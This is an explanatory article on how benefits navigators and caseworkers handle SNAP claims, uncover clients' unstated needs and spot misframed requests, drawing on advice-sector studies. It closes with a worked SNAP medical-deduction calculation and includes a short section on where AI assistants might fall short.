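# What Benefits Navigators and Caseworkers Know That AI Assistants Lack

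## What do benefits navigators and caseworkers do?

Benefits navigators help people find, claim and keep public benefits such as food aid, health coverage, disability payments and help with rent. They work outside the agency that decides the claim, often for food banks, legal aid offices, hospitals or telephone helplines. In Britain they are called advisers. Eligibility workers are the agency employees who interview claimants, check their proof and decide whether to grant the benefit. "Caseworker" is a looser term for anyone in an agency or nonprofit who handles the case of a client, meaning a person who seeks or receives help.

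An AI assistant is a conversational system that runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to reply to what people write or say. Clients can ask it questions directly, and caseworkers can consult it while handling a case.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food benefit formerly called food stamps, offers a good example of the work navigators and caseworkers do because its rules are public and very detailed. It is also shrinking, with about 5.5 million people losing SNAP in the year before November 2026, according to PBS News' *Trump administration plans to make it harder to get grocery assistance* (2026). The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the program while the states run it, expects a proposed rule change to end eligibility for about 6.3 million more by fiscal year 2029.

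### One claim, from first question to appeal

In an invented but ordinary case, a 34-year-old woman and her eight-year-old son have been sleeping in her sister's spare room since she lost her apartment. The warehouse where she works has cut her shifts. At a food pantry, she asks a navigator whether she can get SNAP even though her sister earns a decent wage.

Under the federal rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification of Eligible Households*, people who live together but customarily buy and cook their food separately count as separate households. Spouses must apply together even if they do this, and so must parents and any children under 22 who live with them, but adult sisters need not. So the navigator asks how the family buys and cooks its food. If the woman shops and cooks separately for herself and her son, her sister's wages are left out of the calculation. If she had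 listed everyone at the address as one household, those wages could have led to a denial.

A valid application needs only a name, an address and a signature. A client can submit it the day she first contacts the office, before any interview and with the rest of the form blank. If the agency approves the claim, her benefits run from the filing date. A client who does not know this may spend two weeks collecting pay stubs first and lose two weeks of food benefits, so a navigator has her file the same day. Households in immediate need can also get expedited service, which has a seven-day deadline instead of the usual 30 days.

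An eligibility worker must interview her, by telephone or in person, before the agency can approve anything, and she may bring anyone she likes. The worker must explore whatever is unclear or missing, not just read the form back to her. USDA's *State SNAP Interview Toolkit* (2023, revised June 2025) recommends open questions, such as "What is your current living situation?" instead of "Are you currently homeless?" The woman in the spare room might well answer no to the second question, and the worker would not learn about the lost apartment. USDA also wants workers to ask about other income when a household spends more than it reports earning, and to screen each member for exemptions from the work requirements. Some exemptions, such as those for poor health or caring for an incapacitated relative, may not be apparent from the form.

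Federal policy requires eligibility workers to look for facts that the client has not volunteered. It also lets them do less of this, because states may save time by focusing the interview on the items that seem to make an applicant ineligible. Navigators help mostly before the interview, by explaining what the worker will ask and why, and by making sure that the client keeps the appointment. If the client misses it, the agency sends a notice and leaves her to reschedule. If the agency hears nothing more, it denies the application on the thirtieth day.

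Providing proof is harder. The agency must verify her income, identity and residence, among other things, and must give her at least ten days to produce evidence. Pay stubs from before the warehouse cut her shifts would overstate her income, and her employer may ignore her request for a letter. If the employer will not cooperate and no other source is available, the eligibility worker sets a figure from the best available information. The agency must also help her obtain proof if she cooperates, and it must accept any document that reasonably establishes her identity. These protections are of little use to a client who has never heard of them, but a navigator can invoke them. The navigator can also record the dates on which she asked her employer for the letter, and suggest a "collateral contact", such as a landlord, neighbour or other outsider who can confirm a fact by telephone.

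Agencies must decide on an application within 30 days of filing, but they often miss the deadline. The journalist Jess Huff reported in *Texas SNAP participation drops to a 17-year low* (2026) that Texas was processing 64 percent of applications on time, against a required 95 percent. Navigators and caseworkers therefore regularly follow up with agencies that haven't responded.

Approval lasts for a fixed certification period, and most households must be interviewed again at least once every 12 months, according to USDA's *Regulatory Basis for Interviews*. If a client filed for renewal on time but her benefits lapsed because she missed a step, the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) gives her 30 days after the period ends to complete it and have the agency reopen her case, with benefits starting again from the day she acts.

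If the agency moves to cut or stop her benefits during the period, the Code of Federal Regulations generally requires at least ten days' written warning, with the reason and her right to a hearing. She has 90 days to request a hearing, and can do so just by saying she wants to appeal. An earlier deadline may matter more to her, because if she appeals before the warning period ends and her certification has not expired, her benefits normally continue at the old level until the decision, which is due within 60 days at state level. If she loses, the agency will claim the extra money back. A lawyer, relative, friend or other spokesperson may examine the file before the hearing and present her case. Someone also has to judge whether the case is strong enough to risk the debt, which takes more than knowing the deadlines.

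Many claims are denied even though no one has found the household ineligible. Jason Cook, Elizabeth Cox and Chloe East analysed one state's records from 2011 to 2022 in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, which the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, published in September 2026. The state denied 63 percent of new applicants, and 56 percent of those denials were procedural, meaning that the applicant had not completed the process. It denied 40 percent of renewals, and 81 percent of those denials were procedural. Procedural denials therefore ended 35 percent of all new applications and 32 percent of all renewals, according to the Center's *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*.

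A household denied for procedural reasons may not have qualified, since some people drop out because they have found a job. But the state also denied 39 percent of renewing participants who had no earnings, mostly for procedural reasons. Their past earnings don't establish whether they were still eligible, but it seems unlikely that most of them had stopped qualifying. Paperwork itself seems to contribute to denials. When the state waived work requirements, the denial rate fell by five percentage points, entirely because there were fewer procedural denials. We can't tell from the records how many of the remaining denials a navigator would have prevented.

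### Two jobs with different loyalties

The law separates the two roles. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Program administration and personnel requirements*, only state employees under a merit system may conduct the SNAP certification interview or certify a client, with a few exceptions such as disaster aid. The same provision encourages states to use volunteers for outreach, prescreening, and helping people apply and gather proof, which is roughly what navigators do. Navigators also tend to work across several programs. For *AI tools for public benefits*, the technology company Nava PBC interviewed 14 navigators and other specialists, who had deep experience across programs and reached people by telephone and in clinics, hospitals and community settings. An eligibility worker may mention other services, but can consider only what is relevant to SNAP when deciding a SNAP claim.

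A navigator's first loyalty is to the client. An eligibility worker must make sure people get what they are entitled to and, in the same conversation, protect the program against wrong payments. A sensible client may therefore answer a question like "Does anyone help you with money?" differently depending on who asks. A navigator may ask it out of kindness, but answering it for the agency could put the client's benefits at risk.

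Incentives widen the gap. For *It's Like Night and Day*, Barnes, Michener and Rains (2023) interviewed staff and 83 recipients of SNAP, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and WIC, a nutrition program for pregnant women, new mothers and young children. SNAP and Medicaid workers talked about deadlines, error rates and the penalties their units faced, and often saw clients as obstacles to getting the work done. WIC agencies lose administrative money when their caseloads shrink. Their staff made time for personal conversation, and clients described them as a source of support. The recipients used WIC alongside SNAP or Medicaid, so the contrast is not explained by the programs serving different people. Familiarity might explain it, since WIC families come in about four times a year, sometimes for years, and the study cannot separate the effect of knowing someone from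 the effect of the funding formula. Still, WIC's front-line staff also process eligibility, so that task does not in itself make workers cold toward clients.

Barnes and colleagues use "caseworker" for agency staff, as the SNAP regulations do in places, while some other studies use it for navigators at nonprofits. Readers have to check which meaning a study uses, because the mistakes nonprofit staff make in advising people are poor evidence of how often agencies decide claims wrongly.

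### Discretion, burden and tacit knowledge

Eligibility workers apply rules, but they also shape policy through their daily decisions. The political scientist Michael Lipsky described this in *Street-level Bureaucracy* (1980), using the title term for public services whose front-line staff, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, have this influence. He saw a contradiction in these jobs, because the public expects workers to respond to the individual while the number of cases forces them to process people in bulk. Workers cope by relying on routines and rough categories of client. These shortcuts sometimes favour the client, but according to a summary by Lipsky's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, their cumulative effect can divert a policy from its intended direction.

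Discretion is a worker's freedom to choose among actions the rules permit. Some rules grant it explicitly. When a homeless client cannot produce the usual proof of shelter costs, the SNAP regulations require the caseworker to use "prudent judgment", and the worker may accept a plausible claim for several nights' lodging without further documents. Two conscientious workers could decide that case differently and both follow the rules.

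Workers also decide how much attention to give each client. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka, writing for Rorotoko about fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency, describes how a worker must choose whether to hear out a client who has begun to talk about a sensitive problem or cut the story short because the waiting room is full. The job demands efficiency, fairness, responsiveness and respect, which can conflict. Zacka argues that many workers ease this conflict by focusing on one of these demands at the expense of the others, often without realising it.

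Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, define administrative burden as clients' experience of policy implementation as onerous, and divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. For the woman in the spare room, finding out that her sister's wages need not count is a learning cost, chasing her employer for a letter is a compliance cost, and explaining to a stranger how she lost her home is a psychological cost. A navigator can take over much of the learning and some of the paperwork. The psychological cost is harder to reduce, and a helper who asks ten extra questions may add to it, even if the questions are useful.

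Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. An experienced worker may tell from a pause that a client has misunderstood a question, but be unable to say what was different about the pause. Much unwritten knowledge is not tacit. The name of the supervisor who can get a stalled case moving may not be in any manual, but anyone who knows it can tell a colleague.

Much of what researchers know about such skills comes from ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time in a setting, watching people work and talking with them. Zacka's fieldwork lasted eight months. The method is good for finding things that workers do but would never think to mention in an interview, and places where practice departs from the rulebook. One carefully observed case can establish that a practice exists but not how common it is, and without a comparison group it cannot show that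 clients end up better off. Observers also choose what to write down, and their presence may change how people behave.

### Four things an AI assistant might lack

If the woman had asked an AI assistant instead and got worse help than she did at the pantry, it would be true to say that the assistant lacks experience, but that wouldn't identify anything to fix.

The AI assistant might lack information about this client or this office. Nobody has told it that the sisters cook separately, or that the local office has stopped answering its main line. Better reasoning won't supply these facts, so the assistant needs the client's answers, her records or current notes from people who deal with that office.

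An AI assistant might have the information it needs but lack the skill to interpret it. For example, it might average all of an applicant's pay stubs without noticing that the older ones predate a cut in the applicant's shifts. A more capable model might help, as might training on worked cases in which an expert has marked what matters, but more documents would not.

Or the assistant might not be disposed to act without being asked. It could explain the household rule correctly to anyone who asked, yet give this client a table of income limits because she mentioned income. Fixing this depends on how developers train and instruct the assistant, and on whether the product lets it ask the client questions. Human workers can fail in the same way when they are short of time. Unrequested questions also need a limit, since each one places some burden on the client.

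AI assistants also lack standing, which is a recognised right, or at least an accepted position, to act for the client. SNAP has a formal version, the authorized representative. Under the State of Connecticut's *Authorized Representatives (A-Rep) and Authorized Shoppers*, this is normally someone outside the household, aged 18 or over, who knows the household's situation and whom the household has named in writing. The representative can apply for the household and complete the interview in its place. An assistant might know exactly what to tell the agency but have no right to say it for the client, and improving the model would not change that. Lawmakers or agencies would have to change the rules, or a person with standing would have to act on the assistant's advice. Someone would also have to decide who is liable for mistakes. Under the State of Oklahoma's *The application process*, the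 household is liable for any overpayment that results from its representative's errors. If a state extended that rule to software, the client would have to pay for the assistant's errors.

The first three are easy to confuse in a transcript. An assistant that never asks about the kitchen may not know the household rule, may know it but not see that it applies to two sisters, or may see that it applies but answer only what the client typed. A developer who guesses wrong could spend months connecting the assistant to agency records when one line of instruction would have been enough.

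## How do they find needs that clients do not state?

An unstated need is one that a client has but does not mention. The woman at the food pantry asked whether she could get SNAP even though her sister earned a decent wage. She didn't ask about finding a home of her own, or whether she could claim anything for the shifts she had lost. A navigator who answered only her question would have addressed neither need.

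Some of the closest evidence on how advisers uncover needs that clients do not state comes from *A trouble shared* (Moorhead and Robinson, 2006), a study for the British government. Researchers sat in on 178 interviews between advisers and clients at 12 organisations that dealt with housing, benefits or debt: three solicitors' firms, three Citizens Advice Bureaux (local charities that give free advice), three law centres or specialist agencies, and three local council advice services. Advisers also gave them details of 487 other recent cases. Afterwards the researchers telephoned 58 of the clients and found out a good deal that the advisers had not.

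### Why one problem often means several

In 43 percent of the observed interviews, the client had a problem cluster, meaning two or more problems that cross the boundaries between specialisms such as debt, housing and benefits. Advisers reported clusters in 56 percent of their other cases. They may have exaggerated a little, but the higher figure is plausible for casework because advisers tend to resolve simple cases on the spot and keep the harder ones. Moorhead and Robinson estimate that about 40 to 50 percent of clients have clusters. They chose agencies where they expected clusters, so the estimate describes people who seek this kind of advice, not the public at large.

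Most of the problems in a cluster were connected. One client said the council had underpaid his Council Tax Benefit, which helped people on low incomes pay their local tax. He had therefore not paid the tax in full, and the council had summonsed him for the arrears. An adviser who negotiated repayments without challenging the benefit decision would not have dealt with the cause of the debt.

Some problems occur together often enough for advisers to act on the pattern. Half of the 54 observed clients with problems in a rented home also had a benefits problem, so an adviser who sees a letter about rent arrears has good reason to ask about benefits. But the researchers thought it was just as important that other problems occurred together unpredictably. Homeless clients had an average of 2.7 problems each, and these could include almost anything. An adviser who knows only the usual combinations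 will miss a lot, so advisers also need some way to bring out problems they don't expect.

### The interview, step by step

In the first meeting, the adviser has to establish trust, let the client tell the story, probe it, give advice, check that the client has understood, and invite any further issues. Burton (2018) draws this list from earlier research and lawyers' training manuals in *Justice on the line*. Burton observed 22 interviews in 2014, half by telephone and half in person, mostly at a national charity that gave housing advice under legal aid, the state scheme that pays for legal help. Burton also held 40 research interviews, 20 with lawyers or advisers and 20 with clients, about their experience of the work.

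The adviser begins with an open question and then mostly keeps quiet. Clients often don't know which facts matter, and advisers who start with narrow questions will hear only about the problems they already have in mind. A solicitor told Moorhead and Robinson that other issues tend to emerge when clients seem to be going off on a tangent. Burton's doctoral thesis, *Calling for Justice* (2015), quotes an adviser who admitted that what clients add is sometimes rubbish but had also heard crucial details that way, such as what a council official had told them. Half of the ten advisers who worked face to face said, without being asked, that silence was useful. In her own research interviews, Burton found that clients sometimes went on if she waited a few seconds after an answer.

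Letting people talk can make an interview disorganized. Some of the face-to-face interviews jumped between topics without a clear plan, and Burton thought clients would have followed them better if the adviser had explained at the start how the meeting would go.

The adviser then goes back over the story, asking questions to fill gaps and test anything that doesn't fit. These questions also show the client which facts matter. One Citizens Advice client was completing a benefits form about a man who had to be on oxygen from 5:30 p.m. to 8:15 a.m. The form asked about help in general terms, and to the client the answer to every question about needing it seemed to be no. The adviser asked specifically how they managed with the oxygen, then went through the answers again and pointed out that they did need help and that saying so was not lying. People who have arranged their lives around an illness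 may well stop thinking of the arrangements as needs.

#### Reading what the client brings

Advisers can compare a client's version of events with letters and accounts. One adviser told Burton that clients often say they have an eviction order when the paper is actually a notice from the start of the process, a court date, a possession order or an eviction warrant. Each calls for a different response, so a client who has confused them may also be asking for the wrong kind of help.

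In one interview that Burton observed, the adviser went through a client's rent account and noticed a long gap in her Housing Benefit, which helped tenants on low incomes pay their rent. When the adviser asked about the gap, the client said she had been severely depressed at the time. She had come in about her housing and might never have mentioned her health if the adviser had relied only on what she chose to say. To find this out, the adviser had to know what a normal rent account looks like, spot the missing months and ask about them.

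Advisers also find unstated needs by reading clients' unopened letters. They described clients who arrived with carrier bags full of post they were too anxious or frightened to read. When one client admitted that she had stopped opening letters during a period of depression, her adviser told her to bring in everything the council sent from then on. Such clients may not know what is happening in their own case until someone reads them the letters, so open questions would not reveal it.

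#### Following a trigger to its consequences

A trigger is an event that sets off other problems. When Moorhead and Robinson looked at how clients' problems had begun, 32 clients gave some indication of a cause.

| What set off the problems | Clients | What tended to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Illness, disability or bereavement, their own or a close relative's | 9 | Debt, the costs of caring for someone, problems with sickness or disability benefits |
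| A benefits problem | 7 | Debt, sometimes along with housing or relationship trouble |
| A current or former partner | 6 | Bills that the partner had secretly stopped paying, debts after separation |
| Work | 6 | Benefits problems, debt, bankruptcy |
| Housing | 4 | Repair costs, service charges or higher rent, leading to debt and threats of eviction |

The counts are small, and some clients blamed events that could not logically or chronologically have been the cause. Still, an adviser might use the table to decide what to ask next. If a client mentions that her husband has had a stroke, the adviser has reason to ask about disability benefits, the cost of caring for him and whether they can still live in their flat.

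Advisers can also use triggers to look ahead. The researchers observed a man who had been made redundant and seemed to have a possible claim for unfair dismissal. He was already handling debts by himself, and his tenancy agreement barred tenants on benefits, which he might soon have to claim. The researchers thought early advice on benefits and debt could well have helped him. To give it, the adviser would have had to raise both subjects in an interview about employment law.

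#### Asking what else there is

Inviting clients to raise other issues matters because they often wait for permission. They may assume that a housing adviser handles only housing, or that they have used up their time. The invitation has to be specific, because "Is there anything else?" leaves clients to judge what counts, which many can't do. Asking about council tax, unpaid bills or illness in the household gives them something to recognise.

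### How much does good interviewing reveal?

Clients stated most of their problems openly at the start. About 12 percent emerged only implicitly, when the adviser asked or picked up on something in the conversation. Moorhead and Robinson found that this happened more often with problems outside a specialist's own field. They thought the most likely explanation was that clients held back problems they considered off topic and advisers steered away from what they didn't know.

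The researchers also recorded four habits that they expected to bring out more problems. Clients revealed an average of 1.6 problems when advisers frequently asked for additional facts, compared with 1.4 when advisers did so only sometimes. For both note-taking and stating a plan of action, the averages were 1.7 and 1.4. For checking that the adviser had understood the client, they were almost the same, at 1.6 and 1.5.

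These results give only limited support to the study summary's claim that better interviewers exposed more complex problems. Only the result for note-taking was clearly statistically significant, while those for additional facts and a plan of action were borderline. The cause may also run the other way, since a client with three problems gives an adviser more to write down and ask about. Questioning probably has some effect, but this study can't show that training advisers to ask more would reveal many more needs.

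Specialists often don't deal fully with the problems they find outside their own field. The researchers judged that specialists dealt fully with 86 of 100 problems in their field, either by advising on every aspect or by sending the client to someone who could, but with only 40 of 94 problems outside it. Of the other 54, they acknowledged 28 but did nothing more. A client who mentions a debt and gets only an acknowledgment may reasonably conclude that there was no point in bringing it up.

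### What the interviews missed

The researchers telephoned the 58 clients, went through a list of common types of problem, with examples, and asked whether they had any. Half of the clients (29) had further problems that the interview had not dealt with. These included council tax, immigration, harassment, children's special educational needs and serious complaints about medical care. Moorhead and Robinson judged most of them significant. About half were linked to the problem that had brought the client in, so solving one would have helped with the other.

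One couple went to Citizens Advice with mortgage arrears. They had fallen behind when the husband took time off work to care for his partner after the birth of their child. They believed their insurance covered this situation, but the insurer had turned down their claim. They hadn't mentioned this to the adviser, and thought they might look into it after sorting out a new mortgage. Successfully challenging the insurer might have cleared some of the arrears.

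In another case, a woman saw a housing solicitor about disrepair in the one-bedroom flat where she lived with her two children. The solicitor also told her how to complain about an abusive neighbour. When she mentioned debts, she was told that the firm had no legal aid contract for debt work. It emerged only in the research interview that she was trying to bring an adult son into the country, and that she didn't know where to get advice about overcrowding even though she had just seen a housing specialist.

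Half is a high rate, and the true figure may be higher because some clients will have forgotten problems when the researchers asked. But it doesn't mean that the advisers mishandled half of their interviews, since some of the problems were unrelated to the reason for the visit, and an adviser with a full waiting room can't explore a client's whole life. The researchers also didn't establish how many of these problems advice would have solved.

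They found these needs with only a list and the time to go through it. They had no special rapport with the clients and no files to read. A prompt with concrete examples may therefore be enough to uncover many unstated needs, and that part of the skill is easy to write down.

### Why clients leave things out

Many clients didn't see connections that were obvious to an outsider. Others had lived with a problem for months or years and no longer thought anyone could fix it. A man who had consulted a specialist agency about his job told the researchers that he hadn't mentioned his debts because nobody asked and he felt rushed. He also didn't know where to get help with them.

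Some people know they have a problem and choose not to pursue it. A mother who was seeing a solicitor about contact arrangements had not raised child maintenance, because she didn't want to take money from the father while he wasn't seeing their child. A man fighting an unfair dismissal had also been refused help with his rent and council tax. He told the researchers that he lacked the time and patience to pursue the refusal, which he called "another science". Several people were reluctant to complain about medical treatment. An adviser who pressed any of these people to act would have been overriding a decision rather than uncovering a need.

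Fear also keeps people quiet. One client told Moorhead and Robinson that people are afraid to claim anything new in case they lose what they already have. An adviser can sometimes remove that fear in a sentence by explaining how the new benefit interacts with the existing one, but first has to learn that the client is afraid.

Shame is harder to deal with. Four of the clients Burton interviewed mentioned shame or embarrassment about their situation, and people who have fallen behind with the rent often blame themselves. One adviser had worked for some time with a woman who owed £10,000 in rent before the woman explained that her son, a former gang member, would not leave the house for fear of reprisals. According to the adviser, the disclosure made a significant difference to the case, and the woman kept her home. A checklist at the first meeting probably would not have produced that answer.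 The adviser attributed the disclosure to the good relationship they had built, and doubted that telephone contact alone would have led to it.

Clients who stay silent for these three reasons look the same to an adviser, but they need different responses. A client who doesn't know that a fact matters needs a well-chosen question, and one who is ashamed may need several meetings or a more private way to talk. If the client has considered an option and decided against it, the adviser should mention it once and move on.

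### What disappears on the telephone

In April 2013, the British government cut legal aid sharply and made telephone advice the standard route for some types of case. Housing advice remained available both by telephone and in person, which let Burton compare the two.

The most obvious loss when advice is not given face to face is that the adviser cannot see the client. A man who walked with two sticks doubted that his adviser would have understood how urgent his situation was without seeing him. Face-to-face advisers told Burton that meeting clients in person had led them to discover alcoholism, drug addiction and self-harm. Fifteen of the 20 advisers, including many who worked by telephone, agreed that faces and gestures helped them tell whether a client had understood. They were far less sure that body language could reveal a lie, and studies disagree on whether it can.

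Burton was most surprised by the effect of advisers losing access to clients' documents. Telephone advisers asked clients to find the relevant passage and read it out, but even capable people read through the standard wording and struggled to find the key information. Every client interviewed by telephone about rent arrears disputed the amount, but no adviser could go through the account with them. Most had no easy way to send papers except by post. This loss is the easiest to repair today, since a client can photograph a letter and send it to an adviser or an AI assistant in seconds. Researchers need to test whether an assistant would then notice a missing run of payments and ask about it.

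The telephone also changed how advisers ran the conversation. In person they often let clients tell their story first, but on the telephone they tended to go straight to a series of questions. One explained that he asked his own questions before discussing the reason for the call. Silence on the telephone was awkward, and some clients asked whether the adviser was still there. Several clients raised important matters, such as harassment by a landlord or the personal reasons for their arrears, only as the call was ending, which seemed to happen less in person. Face-to-face interviews averaged 66 minutes and telephone interviews 45, although paperwork accounted for some of the difference.

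All the telephone clients Burton interviewed felt their calls had been long enough. But clients can't easily tell when an adviser has failed to ask something, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the adviser found their unstated needs.

Seven of the ten telephone advisers thought they could make up for missing visual cues by listening closely for hesitation and tone of voice. Burton rarely noted them doing so, but acknowledges that her notes did not systematically record when such cues were absent. In one call, a Spanish-speaking woman sought help with homelessness after domestic violence, with a support worker relaying most of the conversation. The adviser asked a few questions about the violence but dropped the subject when the woman stopped understanding. A few days later, Burton met the woman, spoke to her in English and quickly got a much fuller account. A poor phone line and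 the relayed conversation probably explain much of the difference, though Burton was also a new listener with different aims.

### What the telephone does well

Telephone advisers could usually speak to new clients immediately and were available for longer hours, which matters to someone who faces eviction this week. Several clients were grateful for the speed. Four of the seven telephone clients Burton interviewed found the calls relaxed and easy, and one thought a meeting might have been worse.

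Eight of the ten telephone advisers believed certain clients found it easier to disclose embarrassing or shameful things to someone who couldn't see them. Two mentioned victims of severe domestic violence who they thought could only have sought help anonymously. One client preferred the telephone because she was emotionally fragile and wanted to stay in control. A man with a shaven head liked it because he felt people judged him by his appearance.

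But seven of the 13 face-to-face clients and eight of the ten face-to-face advisers thought sensitive subjects were easier to discuss in person. Some clients, most of them originally from abroad, suspected that strangers might be listening to their calls. Officials had predicted that anonymity would make telephone advice attractive to people from ethnic minorities, but Burton found no support for this.

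People mostly favoured the channel they were already using, as we would expect if they had chosen the one that suited them. At the main charity in the study, 28 percent of face-to-face housing clients had recorded mental health problems, compared with 8 percent of telephone clients. The two systems recorded health differently, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Burton can show how a channel can hide needs but not how often this happens, because the study had only 11 interviews of each kind and the two groups of clients were so different.

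Meeting in person did not guarantee a thorough interview either. Advisers working in person and by telephone failed to ask why a client had fallen into arrears, or whether the property was in such poor repair that the client could use this to offset the landlord's claim. One telephone adviser dealt with the immediate query but never followed up a potentially serious tenancy issue the client had mentioned in passing. Burton attributed most of these lapses to oversight rather than to the telephone.

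## How do they recognise that a client is asking the wrong question?

A misframed request would leave the client's problem unsolved even if answered perfectly. Workers can easily miss the misframing because, unlike a need the client never mentions, the request gives them something definite to respond to. A client who asks how to appeal a SNAP award may get accurate information about the deadline and the hearing, then lose the appeal because the agency had calculated the award correctly from the information she gave.

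### How a need turns into a request

Librarians face the same difficulty. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, a 1968 paper by the librarian Robert Taylor, describes how a person's need changes before a librarian hears about it. It begins as a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably couldn't put into words. It becomes a conscious but ill-defined problem, which the person would describe in a rambling way, and then a clear statement of what they want to know. Finally, the person rewords that statement to fit what they think the library can supply, such as a particular book or journal. Taylor called this last version the "compromised" need.

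A hypothetical SNAP client, aged 67 and living alone, might go through the same stages. At first she only worries about running out of food each month. Then she realises she could buy more food if she spent less at the pharmacy. She might ask a friend how anyone with her bills is supposed to manage. But at the food pantry she asks the navigator how to appeal her SNAP award, because she knows people can appeal.

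SNAP's procedures make that question more likely. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency must tell every applicant in writing about the right to a hearing, and must remind anyone who disagrees with a decision. The agency also gives new recipients a form that lists changes they may have to report, such as a new address or household member. Medical costs are not on the list in the Code's *Reporting requirements* section. A client who thinks her award is too low is therefore more likely to hear about appeals than about the medical costs she could report.

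Taylor recorded interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with librarians and information specialists, whose users included engineers and scientists. One person's request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned into work on a company proposal about commercial aviation. Another person asked whether a certain place existed but needed information on rat repellents. Most of the librarians felt strongly that they had to find out why someone wanted the information. Taylor observed that people often can't define what they want but can discuss why they need it.

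The librarians also tried to find out the subject, the person's background, how the request fitted the library's files and what sort of answer would be acceptable. They sometimes had to negotiate with a messenger, such as a researcher sent by a vice president who hadn't explained the purpose. Navigators face a similar problem when a daughter calls about her mother's benefits and knows what her mother wants but not why.

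Taylor's account helps explain how requests go wrong, but he didn't measure how often they do, and he relied on librarians' descriptions of their own work. Asking for reasons is also riskier in a benefits office than in a library, because a client may fear that her explanation will be used against her, while an engineer usually loses nothing by explaining a project. A navigator can make the question less threatening by asking what the client hopes the appeal will change.

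### Four kinds of mistake

A client who asks the wrong question may be asking about the wrong program, choosing the wrong remedy, holding a false belief about eligibility, or overlooking how one benefit affects another. Some cases involve more than one of these mistakes.

Clients who ask about the wrong program often start with a name they have heard or their most urgent need. One person told Nava about calling 211, a US helpline that connects people with local services. The worker looked beyond a request for "food or shelter" and asked where the caller was living, for how long, how they were eating and whether they needed insurance. The caller may not have named the wrong program, but with the answers, the worker could choose one based on the caller's circumstances rather than their opening words.

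Programs with similar names are also easy to confuse, such as Medicaid and Medicare. Medicare mainly insures people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Even *Benefit Navigation Learnings*, a report on a Connecticut project that advised people about both programs, reports a loss for "Medicaid recipients" in its section on Medicare. A navigator who hears either name should check which card the client holds before explaining any rules.

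A client can pursue a remedy that deals with only part of the problem, as in one case from the West Virginia Office of Inspector General. In January 2026, a woman who received $298 a month in SNAP applied for help with her Medicare premiums. Her application brought her Social Security income into her SNAP case, and on February 12 the agency told her her SNAP would fall to $24 in March. The dispute went to a hearing. When an agency representative asked about her household expenses on February 26, she mentioned medical costs, and the representative told her she would have to report them to the department to get a deduction.

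A hearing could test whether the agency had counted her income correctly, but it was not the normal way to claim a deduction for costs she had never reported. She may still have had good reason to appeal, since a client who appeals in time can usually keep the old benefit until the decision. An advocate might also argue that she had already reported the costs by mentioning them, because the Code of Federal Regulations requires agencies to treat changes reported by telephone or in person the same as those reported on a form.

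False beliefs about eligibility are harder to spot, because clients may not state them or may not apply at all. For example, one Citizens Advice client didn't realise that being on oxygen overnight counted as needing help. An adviser who only recited the eligibility rules might not have corrected that belief.

In the Connecticut project, 6.7 percent of participants said that they or someone in their household was undocumented. *Benefit Navigation Learnings* found that such households usually included someone who might qualify for benefits, but tended not to claim because it might affect an immigration case. A parent may also wrongly believe that one undocumented member disqualifies everyone. A navigator can explain that SNAP's reporting forms don't require people who aren't claiming for themselves to give their immigration status or Social Security number. But whether claiming is safe for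 the family is a separate legal question, and the client may need an immigration lawyer to answer it.

Clients can also be mistaken about why an agency denied them. Some told Nava they believed they had been denied because they filled in the application incorrectly. They may have been right, since many denials are procedural, but a navigator should check the denial notice for the agency's reason before helping someone correct a form.

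### When a new payment affects existing benefits

People who are offered money are likely to ask how much they will get and when. They may not think to ask whether the money will reduce their food benefits or raise their rent.

The Changemaker Fund, a guaranteed-income project for community leaders in and around Hartford, Bridgeport and New Haven, asked everyone that question before they accepted the money. Its eight navigators, all local parents with experience of benefits systems, held 120 consultations. They checked each participant's benefits and used a calculator from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta to estimate how the cash would affect those benefits.

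The navigators had loss estimates for 107 households, which together stood to lose $78,876 a year, or about $740 each. SNAP accounted for $35,016 of the total and Section 8, a federal rent subsidy, for $25,236. Losses varied widely among households. Only about four participants received Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a cash benefit, but estimated TANF losses were $11,160. If those losses fell on the participants who reported receiving TANF, they averaged roughly $2,800 each. The total excludes Supplemental Security Income, a means-tested payment for elderly and disabled people, which 35 percent of participants received.

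During the consultations, the navigators also judged that 70.8 percent of participants might qualify for at least one benefit they weren't already getting, and that nearly half of this group might qualify for three or more. These were screening results, not agency decisions, and the report doesn't establish how many people later received any of these benefits.

All 120 participants took the cash, so the consultations didn't put anyone off. They gave people a chance to plan for a loss and decide whether the money was worth it. A navigator who had advised people with Section 8 to refuse would have made that decision for them. Both navigators and participants found the process too complicated, and participants struggled to remember all the steps.

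The fund had built the consultations into its offer, so the navigators didn't have to notice that anyone had asked the wrong question. That limits what we can learn about their judgment from the project, but it suggests a simple safeguard. Any mention of new income, whether from a grant, a job or another benefit, could prompt a check of everything the client already receives. The navigators needed this advice too, since they received a stipend and some of their landlords wanted proof of the extra income under Section 8 rules.

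### The appeal that should be a reported change

When a 67-year-old wants to appeal her SNAP award, the navigator's first cue is her age. SNAP lets people aged 60 and over, and some disabled people, deduct medical costs above $35 a month from their income. The second cue is that her award calculation has no medical deduction, so the navigator should ask what she spends on medicines, treatment, insurance and travel to appointments.

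Suppose she spends $235 a month on prescriptions, physiotherapy and taxi fares to a clinic, and has reported none of it. Her only income is $1,217 a month from Social Security, and her rent and allowable utility costs come to $700. She lives in one of the 48 contiguous states and meets the other eligibility rules. The calculation below uses the rates for October 2026 to September 2027 in USDA's *SNAP* (2026).

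| Monthly calculation | Medical costs not reported | Medical costs reported |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income | $1,217 | $1,217 |
| Standard deduction | $217 | $217 |
| Medical deduction | $0 | $200 |
| Income after these deductions | $1,000 | $800 |
| Half of that income | $500 | $400 |
| Shelter costs | $700 | $700 |
| Shelter deduction | $200 | $300 |
| Net income | $800 | $500 |
| 30 percent of net income | $240 | $150 |
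| SNAP benefit | $66 | $156 |

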